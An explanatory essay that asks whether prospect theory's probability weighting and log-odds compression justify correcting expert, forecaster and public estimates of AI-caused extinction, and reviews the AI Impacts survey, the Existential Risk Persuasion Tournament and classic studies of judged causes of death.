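# Correcting expert and public estimates of AI catastrophe for probability weighting

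## What probability weighting is

Researchers asked a group of college graduates for the percentage chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When they later asked the same group for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million.

The first figure is 600,000 times the second, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what these people believe. One possible explanation is probability weighting, a pattern in how people choose between risky options in which small probabilities influence their choices more than they should, and large ones less. The idea comes from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky presented in *Prospect Theory* (1979). The theory may suggest that the 2% figure is inflated and that a formula can correct it. Whether that is right depends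 on what the formula describes and on how small the probabilities were in the studies that tested it.

### Odds, log odds and calibration

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 30 red and 70 white ones has a subjective probability of rain of 0.3, or 30%. Such a belief doesn't require a record of past cases, so people can hold one about extinction. *Subjective Probability Correction for Uncertainty Representations* (Yang, Hedayati and Kay, 2023) uses the term slightly differently, for the probability that people act as if they believed, which may differ from the one they would report.

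The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. When a probability is small, the odds are nearly equal to it. For example, a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101.

Log odds, or the logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 1% has −4.6 and 99% has +4.6. The scale is useful because it makes differences between small probabilities easier to see. In percentages, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 differ by less than a tenth of a point, but their log odds are −6.9 and −13.8. The log-odds comparison is the relevant one for deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster, because a thousandfold difference in probability means a thousandfold difference in expected deaths. The two survey answers, 2% and 1 in 30 million, have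 log odds of −3.9 and −17.2, so they are much further apart on this scale than 2% and 98%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster has answered "10%" to 200 questions. If about 20 of the events occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%; if 40 occur, those answers were too low. People can be well calibrated. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with thousands of participants, forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%. But checking calibration requires many questions with known outcomes. Checking forecasts of one in a million would take millions of questions, and if humans went extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts. A good record on ordinary questions is not a substitute for this check. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy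 on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk among participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest about threats to humanity.

### A lottery and an insurance policy

The standard economic theory of risky choice multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory instead values outcomes as gains or losses from a person's current position, with losses counting about twice as much as gains. It also replaces each probability with a decision weight, which measures how much that probability influences the choice.

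The best-known measurements come from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). Twenty-five graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble beside seven sure amounts of money, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then chose again with a more closely spaced set of amounts, which narrowed the range. The gamble's cash equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest amount they refused.

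One of the gambles was like a lottery ticket, with a 1% chance of winning $400. It was worth $4 on average, but the median student valued it at $12. Another gamble carried a 1% chance of losing $400, an average loss of $4. The median student considered it as bad as losing $14 for certain, which is like being willing to pay more than three times the fair price for insurance.

The first choice shows a taste for risk and the second a dislike of it, so neither attitude explains both. Both choices make sense if the 1% chance counts for more than 1% in the decision. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested in 1979 that such overweighting may be part of the appeal of both insurance and gambling. At high probabilities, the attitudes to risk reverse. The median student valued a 99% chance of $400 at $377, less than its average payout of $396. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern of seeking risk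 for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoiding it for likely gains and unlikely losses.

### The 1992 formula

To summarise the choices, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve with a single parameter:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the probability, w(p) is the weight it carries in the choice, and γ (gamma) sets how far the curve bends. When γ is 1, w(p) equals p. When γ is below 1, w(p) is higher than p for small probabilities and lower than p for larger ones, so the curve is shaped like a backwards S. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. In a gamble with only one nonzero outcome, w(p) is that outcome's decision weight. When there are several gains or several losses, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities and uses the differences between the results as decision weights.

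Extinction is a loss, so 0.69 is the natural value to try. For a probability of 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or 0.042. The sum in brackets is 0.042 + 0.993 = 1.035, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives 0.040, so a 1% chance of loss gets about the same weight as a 4% chance would without distortion. The same steps give the other rows below.

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight (γ = 0.69) | Weight divided by probability |
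|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4% | 4 |
| 0.1% | about 0.8% | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 14,000 | 72 |

The exaggeration grows as the probability shrinks. When p is tiny, the denominator is nearly 1, so w(p) ≈ p^0.69. Each tenfold fall in the probability then lowers the weight only about fivefold, so the ratio in the last column roughly doubles.

Even so, the formula is far too weak to account for the survey. It gives a probability of 1 in 30 million a weight of about 1 in 144,000, far below 2%. If the low answer was the honest belief and the high answer a distorted version of it, the distortion must be much stronger than the formula predicts.

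### The bottom of the scale

The last row of the table is calculated from the curve, not observed. The lowest probability Tversky and Kahneman tested on their students was 1%, and they described the curve as a reasonably good approximation only between 5% and 95%. It is already only roughly accurate at 1%. Combined with their estimates for the value of money, it predicts about $15 for the lottery ticket and $10 for the insurance, while the students' median answers were $12 and $14.

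Kahneman and Tversky did not expect the curve to hold at still lower probabilities either. They warned in 1979, and again in 1992, that the weighting function is not well-behaved near its ends, because people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them. Prospect theory does not predict which of these opposite errors a given person will make about a given risk. A later variant, composite prospect theory, allows for both by adding a range of very low probabilities that people disregard, but one still has to find out where that range begins.

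Both errors also appear outside simple laboratory gambles, in insurance against rare disasters. *Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks* (Mankai, Marchand and Le, 2024) pooled 38 studies of what people would pay to cover material losses such as flood damage. On average, they would pay 87% of the expected loss. If everyone overweighted small probabilities as much as the table shows, the average would be well above 100%. According to the paper's account of the literature, people who judge a risk to be below their level of concern tend to neglect it and buy nothing, while others think it far more likely than it is and look hard for protection, so the average describes neither group. The 87% also depends on what people believe the probability to be and how they value money, which means it doesn't cleanly test the weighting function. Studies that gave respondents the probability tended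 to find higher offers.

Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) say in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is once a researcher asks them to think about it. If so, every survey about extinction would push respondents' estimates too high. The idea is plausible, but the support they cite is the 1979 paper, which concerns choices between gambles and did not compare people who had been thinking about a remote risk with people who had not.

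Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another curve from a set of axioms, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. It crosses the diagonal at 1/e, about 37%, for any α, which is close to the crossing point of about one third in the data. In the ordinary range, this curve and the 1992 one are hard to tell apart. With α = 0.77, Prelec's also turns a 1% chance into a weight of about 4%. At one in a million, it gives about 1 in 1,900, seven times the weight that the 1992 formula gives. Data from the middle of the scale cannot show which formula is right, so a correction at such small probabilities would depend on which one it used.

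The parameters are unsettled too. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) collected 812 estimates from 166 papers. It found that they vary greatly between studies, and that features of the experiment and the measurement best predict the variation. The average estimate does match the theory's general pattern, so the backwards S is real as a tendency. But the figure of 0.69 is one median from 25 students and one procedure, and another procedure might well have produced a different number.

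### From choices to stated numbers

The weighting function w describes the choices people make, not the probabilities they believe or report. *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports that people can overestimate a 15% risk when asked about it and still choose as if it were rarer than that. Tversky and Kahneman told their students the probabilities and observed their choices, whereas respondents to a survey about AI have to supply the probability themselves.

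For stated numbers there is a simpler description, a straight line in log odds:

logit(stated) = s × logit(true) + (1 − s) × logit(anchor)

The slope s sets how strongly stated probabilities vary with true ones, and the anchor is the one probability at which the two agree. If s = 1, there is no distortion. If s is between 0 and 1, the stated probabilities are compressed, meaning that each lies closer to the anchor than the true probability does.

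If s = 0.5 and the anchor is 50%, the anchor's log odds are 0, so the second term drops out and the line halves the log odds. An event with a true probability of one in a million has log odds of −13.8. Halving that gives −6.9, which is a stated probability of about 1 in 1,000. The same line turns 1% into about 9%. With the same slope but an anchor of 10%, one in a million becomes about 1 in 3,000. The slope causes most of the distortion at the extremes, but the anchor also matters, and one stated probability isn't enough to determine either.

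Yang and colleagues credit the model to Zhang and Maloney, who proposed it after reviewing research on perceived proportions and subjective probability, and found that it fitted well across many tasks. Compression is the usual result. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion* describes an experiment in which 22 people reported relative frequencies they had just seen on a screen. Most overestimated the small ones and underestimated the large ones, but a few did the opposite. The model describes those few with a slope above 1, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. For example, Yang and colleagues say that voters who see a forecast giving a candidate a 28% chance of winning may act as if the chance were 11%. Correcting for compression in that case would make the error worse.

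Like the weighting function, the line describes the distortion without explaining it. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on noise. In its model, the brain turns a probability into an imprecise internal signal, then makes a best guess by combining the signal with a prior, which is its expectations about which probabilities are common. Three effects distort the guess. Guesses near the ends of the scale shift inward, because an error at 0 or 1 can go only one way. Guesses also shift away from the regions that the brain represents most finely, which turn out to be those near 0 and 1. Finally, the prior pulls guesses towards the probabilities the brain expects to be common.

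Tong and colleagues fitted the model to the judgments of 86 people who estimated the percentage of dots of one colour in a display, and it outperformed a well-established model built on log odds. It also did better on lottery pricing and risky choices. They then ran an experiment in which the percentages clustered around two values. The prior recovered from people's answers shifted to match the new clusters, while the fine resolution stayed near 0 and 1. If that carries over to surveys, part of the distortion depends on the range of probabilities respondents have in mind, and a slope and anchor fitted to one set of questions may be wrong for another. Experiments with dots don't test this at probabilities anywhere near as low as one in a million.

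## The estimates of AI catastrophe and how they were obtained

Most of the commonly quoted figures come from two projects. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A year before the survey, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median answers range from 0.38% to 10%, but the respondents weren't all estimating the chance of the same event.

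| Question | Respondents | Event | Horizon | Answer format | Reward | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, outcome question | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of machines that outperform humans at every task, assuming they will exist | None | Five percentages adding to 100% | $50 for taking part | 5% |
| AI Impacts, extinction question 1 | 1,321 of the same researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Percentage | $50 for taking part | 5% |
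| AI Impacts, extinction question 2 | 661 of the same researchers | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Percentage | $50 for taking part | 10% |
| AI Impacts, extinction question 3 | 655 of the same researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | Percentage | $50 for taking part | 5% |
| XPT | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Percentage | Prizes for forecasting skill | 0.38% |
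| XPT | AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Percentage | Prizes for forecasting skill | 3% |

In log odds, 0.38% is −5.6 and 10% is −2.2. That gap is about a quarter as large as the gap between the answers college graduates gave in two different response formats. Every group in the table answered in percentages, so the table doesn't show what any of them would have answered in another format.

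### What AI Impacts asked

For the outcome question, which everyone in the survey saw, respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 5% median is therefore a conditional probability. A researcher who answered 5% but gives such machines only a 50% chance of ever existing is committed to an overall risk from them of 2.5%.

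Each respondent also answered one of three extinction questions, assigned at random. In the first, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

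A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more. It doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe, a misreading that AI Impacts warned against in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported means of 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4% for the first, second and third extinction questions. The standard deviation for the first was 23 percentage points. The outcome question, where the answers had to add up to 100%, had a mean of 9%.

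On the outcome question, 38% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with 47%, 51% and 41% on the three extinction questions. At most 36% answered 0% to the outcome question, because 64% gave a non-zero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad result.

The medians are an imprecise measure of change, probably because people like round numbers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the outcome question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. The 10% median on the second extinction question exaggerates the difference from the first. It is double the first question's median, while the mean is only about a fifth higher.

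Even the smaller difference is a problem, though. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. People could also turn very powerful AI into a weapon, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists as the other broad path that worries experts. One path can't be more likely than all of them together, so the second question should have drawn lower answers than the first. Instead, its mean was 3.2 points higher, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording seems to have raised the estimate when it should have lowered it.

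It is also unclear how much of the 5% is about extinction. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts says that it added disempowerment because it cared about anything that amounts to the end of humanity, and concedes that the answers can't separate disempowerment from extinction. Some respondents described other disasters in their comments, which suggests that literal extinction may account for only a small part. A newspaper that reports the median as "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" therefore misstates what the survey asked.

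### Who answered

AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found 18,459 working email addresses. About 15% of those people took the survey. In a pilot, the researchers offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers then offered $50 to everyone. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

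A low response rate distorts the result only if non-respondents would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Most of the characteristics they checked had no significant association with people's answers about the arrival or effects of advanced AI, although women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about one in ten of those contacted were women, which limits the error their underrepresentation could cause.

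About 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts worked out the worst case, in which the missing 5% were the least worried people and another 5%, also the least worried, skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

Another check tests whether people already worried about AI made up much of the sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

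These checks make it hard to attribute the headline figure to a disproportionate number of worried researchers answering the survey. They provide less evidence about the 85% who never replied. Half of the 15% who did reply put the risk at 5% or more, so the survey directly establishes that view for only 7.5% of the researchers contacted, or about one in thirteen. Extending the result to the rest requires the reasonable but unverified assumption that people who resemble the respondents in career, region and gender also resemble them in opinion.

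Researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher answers to the extinction questions, with a median of 9%. It is unclear how much higher their answers were on the outcome question, because two published tables conflict. In one, Grace and colleagues report that 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In the other, the median for people who had thought more is 5%. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%, so at least one table contains an error or is mislabeled. The extinction medians are safer to use, but they don't show that thinking about the subject raises the estimate, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

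### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

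His point about the assumption applies to the outcome question, which asked respondents to imagine such machines. The three extinction questions don't include that instruction, and their medians are no lower. This is some evidence that the assumption didn't create the 5%, but it isn't decisive, because the extinction questions came at the end of the survey, after the outcome question had introduced the assumption.

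In response to the broader criticism of the survey's framing, AI Impacts says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Comparing the two halves' answers would be the natural way to test whether that order matters.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't say how AI would kill everyone, or what the AI could do or when. This is a serious weakness for anyone correcting the numbers, because two people who both answer 5% may have different events in mind.

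Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation. Authors with more than 1,000 citations did respond less often, at 69% of the usual rate, but this made little difference to the answers. Overall, 58% of respondents put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations, 56% of those with more than 10,000, and 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

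Critics also objected to the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. AI Impacts replies that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, to reduce bias. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her defence treats the survey as a measure of opinion within the profession, and Grace and her co-authors acknowledge that the forecasts are rough and probably unreliable. Dietterich wanted a measurement of the risk itself, which a 16-minute questionnaire was unlikely to provide.

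AI Impacts has also considered whether people who answered "5%" might have meant a far smaller number. It argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million, but felt they had to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% and above are even harder to explain this way. This is a good reason to doubt that all the answers are confused, but testing that would require another response format.

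### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT had far fewer participants, and each did far more work. It ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They next discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's forecasts and reasoning before giving their final answers. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy on questions whose answers would be known early and for predicting what other forecasters would say.

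The organisers also defined their events more narrowly than AI Impacts did. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years, and extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left eight billion people alive, this would count as severe disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey but as neither event in the XPT.

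| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The expert figures for risk from AI come from AI specialists, while those for risk from any cause come from all the experts. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general.

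These groups were small, so the medians are imprecise. Grace and colleagues, who summarise the tournament alongside their own survey, give a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. The experts' interval covers a twentyfold range and slightly overlaps the superforecasters'. It reflects only the uncertainty from sampling a few dozen people. A larger sample would narrow it but would not correct any bias the experts shared.

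The tournament has "persuasion" in its name because the organisers originally wanted to see whether people who disagreed about these risks would move closer together after hearing each other's arguments. On AI they mostly did not. After months of forecasting and debate, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

A shared habit of inflating small percentages wouldn't explain that gap. Suppose both groups compressed their beliefs as the log-odds line describes, with a slope of 0.5 and the same anchor. The line halves distances in log odds, so the gap between their beliefs would be twice the gap between their answers on that scale. An eightfold difference in stated probability would then correspond to a difference of about 65-fold in the odds they believed. Correcting everyone's answers with the same formula would therefore move the superforecasters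 and the experts further apart.

Selection bias is a larger concern here than in the AI Impacts survey. The experts were volunteers willing to spend months forecasting human extinction, and they were more likely than the superforecasters to drop out. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This difference could have raised the experts' median, since the movement attracts people who worry about AI, but it could also be a result of expertise, since few people outside such circles study extinction for a living. The tournament's data are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

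### Other panels

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked a very similar outcome question to AI Impacts' and got a lower estimate. They surveyed people who had published at two of the same conferences, and the 524 respondents gave a median of 2% for "extremely bad". AI Impacts found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The gap is small compared with the differences that wording and format make, but it shows that estimates can vary even when people in the same profession answer much the same question.

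People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not restrict the cause to AI. Most of the difference from the AI Impacts survey is probably due to who answered, since few people choose to work on a danger they consider remote.

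The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, has since asked about less extreme events. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% probability to a "major AI-driven harm event" by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

On extinction, the superforecasters' estimates were far below the experts', but on this question they were slightly above, so superforecasters don't simply give low answers whenever a question is about AI. The public gave the lowest estimate of the three groups. Reading these figures as estimates of extinction risk would wrongly suggest that forecasters had raised theirs more than a hundredfold since 2022, because they were answering a different question.

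Both groups also said that, if such an event occurs, there is a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. The 50% is conditional, so it needs multiplying by the chance that the event happens at all. For the experts that gives roughly 31% by 2035, and for the superforecasters 35%. (These are approximations, since the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the products.)

Forecasting Research Institute panellists also thought a global AI-related catastrophe was about five times as likely with rapid progress in AI capabilities as with slow progress. A forecaster who gave 1% in 2022 may have been averaging over fast and slow futures, and could now give a much higher figure without changing their view of how dangerous fast progress is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that the circumstances behind such estimates have changed dramatically in a single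 year, as AI systems have become more autonomous and better at speeding up AI research. Neither the XPT nor the 2023 survey reflects that change.

### Answers in words

Many surveys do not collect probabilities. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. This share of respondents is easily mistaken for a probability of catastrophe. Someone who considers a 1% chance "plausible" would agree, as would someone who thinks the catastrophe is almost certain.

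Public polls often offer phrases such as "somewhat likely", which have the same drawback. Each phrase covers a range of probabilities, and respondents may not agree on what that range is. Defining the phrases with numbers fixes this, but the categories can still be too broad to separate very different probabilities. In a question about whether AI systems will be able to explain their decisions, AI Impacts defined "very unlikely" as below 10% and "unlikely" as 10% to 40%. On that scale, 5% and 1 in 30 million are both "very unlikely", and the whole disagreement between the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts would fit inside that category.

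Other polls ask what people want done. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Such a preference combines a belief about the risk with judgments about how bad the outcome would be and what would be lost by delaying. A person could want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, or because of a near-certain loss of jobs, which also worried the Americans in the CBS poll. Inferring a probability from the preference therefore requires knowing the person's other judgments.

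### Individual estimates

Prominent people in the field have given estimates near both 0% and 100% for "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put it at 99%. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers it effectively zero. A formula that scales log odds cannot correct an answer of zero, because zero has no finite log odds.

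A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts looked into why they disagree so widely. Respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that may escape control. Those least familiar with basic AI safety concepts also tended to be the least concerned. As in the AI Impacts survey, it is hard to tell whether people worried because they knew more or learned more because they were worried.

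Public statements seldom define the event as carefully as a forecasting question. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported the reaction. "More than 10%" is a lower limit, so it should not be averaged with other people's best guesses as though it were 10%. Its horizon is also much shorter than the XPT's. If the risk were the same every year, 10% in a decade would mean about 54% by 2100, but Hubinger may not think the risk is constant, and someone who expects it to peak soon would not.

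Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave no number. Chivers quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a statement published by Axios, Christiano said he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could die if that happens. Calculating a probability of catastrophe from this would require his probabilities that someone builds superintelligence, that alignment is still inadequate at that point, and that most people die if humanity permanently loses control.

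## Finding where the distortion arises: belief, answer or choice

Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles, but the AI researchers and forecasters above stated probabilities. Whether their numbers need correcting depends on whether people make the error in forming a belief, in putting a number on it, or in acting on it.

### Judging first, weighting second

A lottery player who knows the odds only has to decide how much they matter. Most real decisions come without known odds, so Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, split them into two stages. A person first judges how probable an event is. The person then weights that judgment when choosing, with the same function that describes choices between gambles with known odds. In symbols:

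W(A) = w(P(A))

Here A is the event, P(A) is the probability the person judges it to have, and W(A) is its influence on the choice.

Suppose someone judges the chance of an AI catastrophe to be 1%, and weights losses as the median student did in 1992. When deciding what to pay for protection, this person treats the 1% as if it were about 4%. But the person should still answer 1% when asked in a survey how likely the catastrophe is, because the weighting applies only to choices. An analyst who assumed that the answer already contained the weighting, and ran the formula backwards to remove it, would get 0.13%, about an eighth of what the person believes.

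Wakker's *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief* gives a similar example. If an event with a probability of 0.001 has a decision weight of 0.01, the person may be counting it ten times as much in the decision without believing it is ten times as likely as it is.

Wakker also shows how to recover the belief from choices alone. A researcher offers someone $100 if it rains tomorrow, then finds the known chance of winning $100 that the person considers equally attractive. If that chance is 30%, the person believes rain is 30% likely. Any overweighting or underweighting of a 30% chance affects both bets equally, so it cancels out.

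The method works less well when people care where the uncertainty comes from. In a classic example, people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whether they are betting on red or on black. Matching their bets on the unknown urn to known chances would give less than 50% for each colour. Beliefs about the two colours would have to add up to 100%, so these figures also reflect a dislike of unknown odds.

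There is some evidence that people can distort probabilities when judging them without distorting them further when choosing. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, had professional options traders price gambles. When the traders knew the odds, their prices matched the average payouts, with no sign of probability weighting. When the payout depended on future stock prices, the familiar pattern appeared, in which an event raised the price more if it made a payout possible than if it made a possible payout somewhat likelier. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the traders' judged probabilities, which were subadditive, meaning that the probabilities of the parts added up to more than the probability of the whole. These traders' forecasts would therefore contain no probability weighting to correct.

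*Weighing Risk and Uncertainty* extended overweighting from known probabilities to unknown ones, and Wakker concludes from later experiments that people distinguish less well between levels of likelihood when nobody has told them the odds. According to Baillon et al. (2012), people treat uncertainty too much as if it were fifty-fifty. In Wakker's extreme case, a person has only three degrees of belief: impossible, possible and certain. That person can't express the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, because both are "possible".

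The two-stage account describes how people turn beliefs into choices, but survey respondents only have to report a belief as a number. Rounding, a misread question or an awkward response format can change that number without changing the belief. Probability weighting can also affect it, but only if giving the answer is itself a gamble, as it may be when the respondent's payment depends on the answer.

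### How many people die of botulism?

The best-known evidence about distorted judgments comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). In it, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues compared people's estimates for 41 causes of death with US mortality statistics. In one experiment, they told 40 people that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year and asked how many die from each of the other causes. They gave another 34 people the same task, but told them instead that electrocution kills 1,000 a year. The estimates below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

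| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, motor vehicle group | Estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The motor vehicle group's estimate was about 190 times too high for botulism and 28 times too low for heart disease. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the group's estimates for the two differed only 68-fold. A log-odds line through those two causes alone would have a slope of about 0.33.

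Estimates were most compressed for the rarest causes of death. In the curve that Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted to this group's answers, a rise in actual deaths from 2 to 20 increases the estimate by only about 40%, from roughly 190 to 270, while a rise from 20,000 to 200,000 increases it fivefold. A correction that applies the slope for common risks everywhere would therefore be too weak for rare ones.

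Much of this error seems to lie in people's beliefs, not just in their use of numbers. In another experiment, 111 students saw pairs of causes of death and picked the more common one, which doesn't require a numerical scale. Most picked tornadoes over asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people. Only 20% picked strokes over accidents, although strokes killed nearly twice as many. Other students compared how often English words occur, where the true ratios ran into the thousands, and did not underestimate the large ratios. Difficulty with big numbers is therefore unlikely to explain the compression for causes of death.

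The answers still depended partly on how the researchers asked. The two groups in the table presumably knew equally little about botulism, but the group that had seen the larger reference figure gave an estimate more than four times as high. That group's estimates were higher for 34 of the 41 causes.

People also made errors specific to some causes of death. Lightning and tornadoes killed similar numbers of people, but both groups thought tornadoes killed at least five times as many. In 184 days of a local newspaper, Lichtenstein and colleagues found 278 reported deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide was more common. Causes with more coverage tended to get higher estimates than the general curve predicted, with a correlation of nearly 0.6. The two groups made nearly the same error on each cause, so averaging over more respondents would not have removed it. Telling people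 the likely sources of bias didn't enable them to correct it.

AI catastrophe gets heavy coverage and is easy to picture, so it may be more like a tornado than like diabetes. But among the 41 causes, errors specific to individual causes were much smaller than the general compression. The motor vehicle group's estimates were all within a factor of about seven of the curve, while the curve itself was about 100 times too high for botulism. If the true risk from AI is extremely small, compression is the larger concern.

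Being well informed helped only a little. The researchers gave the paired comparisons to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered some of the best-informed citizens in the area. They picked the right cause 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the students. We can't infer from this how AI researchers would do on a question in their own field.

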